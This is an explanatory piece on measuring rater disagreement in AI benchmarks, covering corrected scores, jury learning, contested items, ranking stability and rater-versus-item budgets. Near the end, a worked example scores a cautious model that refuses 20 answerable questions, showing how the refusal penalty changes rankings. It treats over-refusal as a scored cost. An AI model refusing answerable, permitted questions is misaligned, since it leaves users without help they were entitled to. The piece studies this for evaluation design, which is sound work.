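In Abercrombie and colleagues' study, raters changed 25.6% of their answers about offensive language after two weeks. Either answer could be the flip, so the chance that any single answer is a flip, p, is about 0.15. If 60% of ratings for a comment are "toxic", the formula puts t, the share of people who actually hold that view, at 64%. A classifier that calls the comment toxic gets full marks on the usual test, because the majority agrees. It gets 64% on the corrected test, because 36% of people hold the other view. Counting individuals instead of the majority lowers the score from 100% to 60%, and removing the flips raises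 it slightly, to 64%.

On a well-known toxicity task, correcting for disagreement among raters lowered the reported score from 0.95 to 0.73. The score is the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that a classifier ranks a random toxic comment above a random harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5. Even a hypothetical classifier that predicted every merged label perfectly could reach only 0.73. The correction made little difference on tasks where people mostly agree, such as recognising objects in pictures.

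The lower score doesn't mean the classifier makes more mistakes than people thought. Some of the drop is unavoidable, because a site has to either remove a comment or leave it up, and somebody will object either way. Knowing the highest achievable score is still useful, because a team with a score of 0.72 has almost nothing to gain from a better model and might do more by letting users set their own filters.

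The correction works least well for undecided raters. If a rater would call the care-home reply harmful six times out of ten, the method takes "harmful" as their primary label and treats the other four answers as flips, though those answers may reflect real doubt. Repeated questions can also give a misleading flip rate if they are easier than the rest, as attention checks often are.

### Choosing the jury openly

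Once each person's view counts separately, someone has to decide whose views to include. In later work on toxic comments, Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022), in *Jury Learning*, let the people who use a classifier make that choice explicitly:

1. The team starts with a dataset that records who gave each rating and some facts about them, such as gender or political affiliation.
2. The user decides how many seats on a jury go to each group.
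3. A model learns to predict how every individual rater would judge a new comment.
4. The system repeatedly fills the seats with random raters from the chosen groups and averages each jury's predicted ratings.
5. The verdict is the median of those averages.

For the care-home reply, a team might give four seats to carers, four to people over seventy and four to everyone else. The system can show how many juries with the same make-up would have decided differently, and the smallest change in the seats that would reverse the verdict. For models X and Y, the result reverses at a two-thirds share for group A.

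The researchers asked 18 moderators of online communities to compose juries. Compared with the juries implied by the original dataset, the moderators' juries had 2.9 times the share of non-White people and 31.5 times the share of non-binary people. Using the moderators' juries changed 14% of the classifications.

The 14% shows that the make-up of the pool matters in practice, but not that the new verdicts were better. There is no independent standard for judging that, and a different 18 moderators might have chosen other juries. Those who choose the jury still have more power than those who live with its decisions, but the method makes the choice visible, so people can object to it.

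The jurors' ratings are also predicted by a model. Its predictions for individuals were off by an average of 0.62 points, compared with 1.05 points for a standard model trained on merged labels. That is a big improvement, but the error is still sizeable. The predictions are likely to be worst for people in small groups, if the model has few similar raters to learn from. If nobody over seventy rated the original data, the system can't include jurors of that age. The simulated jurors also don't deliberate, as a real jury would.

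A benchmark that already has enough ratings from each group can publish scores for several stated mixes of raters, and let readers enter their own mix, without predicting ratings. This is more informative than a single "representative" score, particularly when the people most affected by a model's answers are a small part of the population.

### Clear cases and contested ones

Another option is to keep every rater but score the clear and contested items separately. He et al. did this in their reanalysis of LLM judges for software engineering. The table shows agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) on how well 400 commit messages explained the reason for a change.

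| Messages | Number | Between individual people | One person and the median of the others | GPT-4 and the panel's median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 400 | 0.69 | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| All six people gave the same score | 85 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.58 |
| Scores within one point | 115 | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.76 |
| Scores two or more points apart | 200 | 0.40 | 0.57 | 0.63 |

The overall figure of 0.75 suggests that GPT-4 is almost as good as a person. But it did worst on the messages that all six people scored the same, where a different answer is most likely to be a mistake. This result needs caution because most of those messages got similar scores to each other, which lowers alpha for the same reason as in the kappa paradox. Three much newer models, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5, did no better overall, with values of 0.60 to 0.64.

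On the contested messages, GPT-4 seems to outscore people by 0.63 to 0.40. Comparing one person with the median of the others raises the human score to 0.57. When the researchers used three of the six people to pick out contested messages and the other three to score them, GPT-4's remaining lead was only 0.03. Any team that separates out contested items should also use different raters to select and score them.

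On harm benchmark items where nearly everyone agrees, the team can check whether the judge gives the same answer as the raters. On contested items, matching the majority is weak evidence that a judge is good, so it is better to compare the judge's spread of answers with the raters' spread. Guerdan and colleagues did this to avoid picking the wrong judge when raters had to choose a single answer.

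He and colleagues also propose a single score in which 0 means random guessing and 1 means agreeing with people as closely as they agree with each other. The score gives more weight to items on which people agree, so the most contested messages make up half of this dataset but get only 17% of the weight. This weighting is sensible for finding a competent judge of commit messages. In a benchmark of harm, it would give little weight to the moral conflicts that may matter most, including the care-home reply, so the team should still report the contested items separately.

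### When rankings survive disagreement

Models often keep the same ranking even when raters disagree. The clearest test is in *STABLEVAL* (Bonagiri, Anderias and colleagues, 2026), which compared a majority vote with a more elaborate counting rule on four datasets.

Their rule uses Dawid and Skene's model to estimate the probabilities that an answer is incorrect, partly correct or correct. Instead of choosing one level, it averages the points for all three, weighted by those probabilities. If the probabilities are 10%, 30% and 60%, and a partly correct answer is worth half a point, the answer earns 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 1 = 0.75 points. A majority vote would probably give it a full point. The researchers measured stability by leaving out some raters at random and checking whether the ranking of AI systems changed.

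| Dataset | Systems | Answers rated | Unanimous | Systems that changed rank under the new rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench (chatbot answers) | 6 | 960 | 16.6% | 0 |
| ConvAbuse (abuse in conversations) | 2 | 2,894 | 78.4% | 0 |
| QAGS (accuracy of summaries) | 2 | 953 | 65.6% | 0 |
| MSLR (medical summaries) | 6 | 39 | 69.2% | 5 |

MT-Bench had by far the most disagreement, yet both rules put its six models in the same order. The scores did change. Vicuna 13B rose from 0.48 to 0.62, for example, but stayed in fourth place because the models above and below it had very different scores. Leaving out raters moved a model by about 0.26 places under a majority vote and 0.20 under the new rule, so rankings changed little under either rule, and less under the new one.

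The ranking was unstable on MSLR, even though raters agreed much more often. Each system had only four to eight answers, so changing one answer could move a system's score by more than the gap between first and second place. The new rule was slightly less stable than a majority vote there, because two raters and 39 answers provide little information about each rater's reliability. The number of answers and the gaps between systems affected the ranking's stability more than the level of agreement did.

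Bonagiri and colleagues state as a general result that a majority vote is unstable whenever at least one item depends on a single vote. Their proof sketch also requires the systems' scores to be close enough for one item to change their order. On MT-Bench, only the top two models were that close. GPT-4 led GPT-3.5 Turbo by 0.01 points under a majority vote, and the two swapped places under the new rule if ties counted as wins.

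*Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (Mao, 2026) reports an even sharper contrast between low agreement and consistent rankings. Two people judged whether later research had answered questions generated by AI systems, with a kappa of only 0.17. Absolute success rates depended heavily on the judge, but comparisons between types of system came out the same way under three judges. In the main comparison, 39% of one type's questions were answered, against 15% of the other's. The topic was astronomy, though, and the three judges were probably language models, which may share biases that a varied group of people would not.

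There is also evidence that raters share an underlying ranking even when their individual judgements differ. For *UtilityBench* (Lei, Yang and colleagues, 2026), 25 graduate students looked at sets of four questions and picked the one where a wrong answer would do the most damage and the one where it would do the least. Three students judged each set. The researchers combined these choices with a Bradley–Terry model, which scores the questions so that those with higher scores tend to be judged more damaging to get wrong. The students often disagreed, but as the researchers added more of their judgements, the combined ranking agreed more closely with one produced by several language models, reaching a final correlation of 0.71.

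People and language models also tended to agree about questions of the same kind, so their agreement didn't come only from ranking medical questions above algebra. To test this, the researchers repeatedly shuffled the models' scores among questions from the same source. None of the 9,999 shuffles gave a correlation as high as the observed 0.71.

The result is good evidence that value-laden ratings aren't entirely personal. But the students ranked mistakes by severity, which is partly a matter of fact. They didn't rank models or decide whether lying to a parent is wrong. The more stable average also doesn't prove that the students shared a view, since an evenly split group would produce a stable average too. The match with the language models makes such a split less likely but doesn't rule it out.

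Lei and colleagues also show that changing the penalty for refusals can change a ranking. Their benchmark gives a point for a correct answer, deducts points for a wrong one according to its severity, and deducts a fixed penalty for refusing a question the model could have answered. The order of 20 models barely changed when this fixed penalty was between 0.5 and 4 points. It changed more noticeably at 8 points and substantially at 16 and above.

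The penalty for refusals can change which model ranks higher. In a simplified example with 100 answerable questions, a cautious model gets 70 right and 10 wrong and refuses 20, while a bolder one gets 75 right and 20 wrong and refuses 5. If each right answer earns 1 point, each wrong answer loses 5 and each refusal loses C, the cautious model scores 20 − 20C and the bolder one scores −25 − 5C. The cautious model scores higher only if C is below 3. Evidence about users can help in choosing C, but the choice also depends on whose inconvenience matters and how much.

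Rankings are therefore most likely to stay the same under different raters or counting rules when the gaps between models are large, each model has many answers, and raters differ mainly in strictness or through random mistakes. They can easily change when the leading models are nearly tied or when groups prefer different models. Going by VOIR DIRE's figures, for example, American images would score higher on average than Chinese ones if Americans made up more than about 28% of the raters.

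Leaving out random raters doesn't test for that second problem. If 90% of the pool came from group A, X would come first almost every time, whichever raters the team left out. The ranking would look very stable, but adding enough people from group B would reverse it. Rules based on Dawid and Skene's model could make matters worse by treating members of group B as unreliable. Bonagiri and colleagues acknowledge that their method could obscure minority perspectives if teams misapply it.

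A team should therefore recalculate its ranking with different mixes of rater groups and different counting rules. It should also choose its main rule before it sees which model wins, since a developer could otherwise pick whichever rule favours its own product. If two models swap places under reasonable alternatives, reporting a tie is more honest than naming a winner.

### More items or more raters?

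A team that can pay for 5,000 ratings could get five for each of 1,000 answers or 50 for each of 100. Rating more answers reduces the risk that a model scores well only because the questions happened to suit it, and using more raters per answer reduces the risk that the result depends on a few unusual raters.

If the same K people rate all N answers, the variance of a model's average score is roughly

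I/N + R/K + E/(NK)

where I is the variation between answers, R is the variation between raters, and E is everything else. The last term is fixed by the budget, because NK is always 5,000. The variance is lowest when

K = √(5,000 × R/I)

The best design has 50 people and 100 answers if raters vary half as much as answers do (R/I = 0.5), but 10 people and 500 answers if R/I is only 0.02. When the team compares two models using the same raters for both, R measures only how much people differ in their preference for one model over the other, which could still be large for a value-laden benchmark.

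A statistical analysis that ignores how each rater behaves across items will underestimate how many raters are needed. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) examined this with simulations based on real datasets. On the DICES conversations, for one measure of error, the best number of raters per item rose from 40 to 100 once the simulation tracked this behavior. On a toxicity dataset, it rose from 9 to 20. The total number of ratings needed for a reliable result also rose.

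These figures are far above the three or five raters per item that many benchmarks use. They depend on the dataset, the measure and the size of the difference that a team wants to detect. They also contrast with advice from less contested tasks. In simulations of image labelling, *KαLOS finds Consensus* (2026) reports that adding raters beyond about six to eight raised measured agreement very little. But when the simulated raters belonged to two sizeable groups with different conventions, agreement stayed lower even with more raters. For a moral question, extra raters may only measure the division more precisely.

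As with group averages, spreading the ratings over more people also helps. If a team has five new people rate each answer, no one person has much effect on the average score, but recruiting and training so many people costs more.

The right balance also depends on what the team wants to publish. A few ratings per answer can be enough for an average over many answers if the pool is large and varied, but a claim about one answer needs many more. Suppose 60% of the population thinks the care-home reply is harmful. A random panel of five will have a majority for "harmful" 68% of the time, compared with 85% for a panel of 25 and about 98% for a panel of 101. The standard error of the measured share is 22 percentage points with five raters and 5 points with 100.

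A practical compromise is to have a few raters judge every answer, then add more raters for the contested ones. The team should estimate how divided people are on those answers from the new ratings alone, because it used the old ratings to choose the answers. It should also send some of the apparently clear answers to new raters, since five raters chosen at random would all call a reply "fine" about 13% of the time even if a third of the population would call it harmful.
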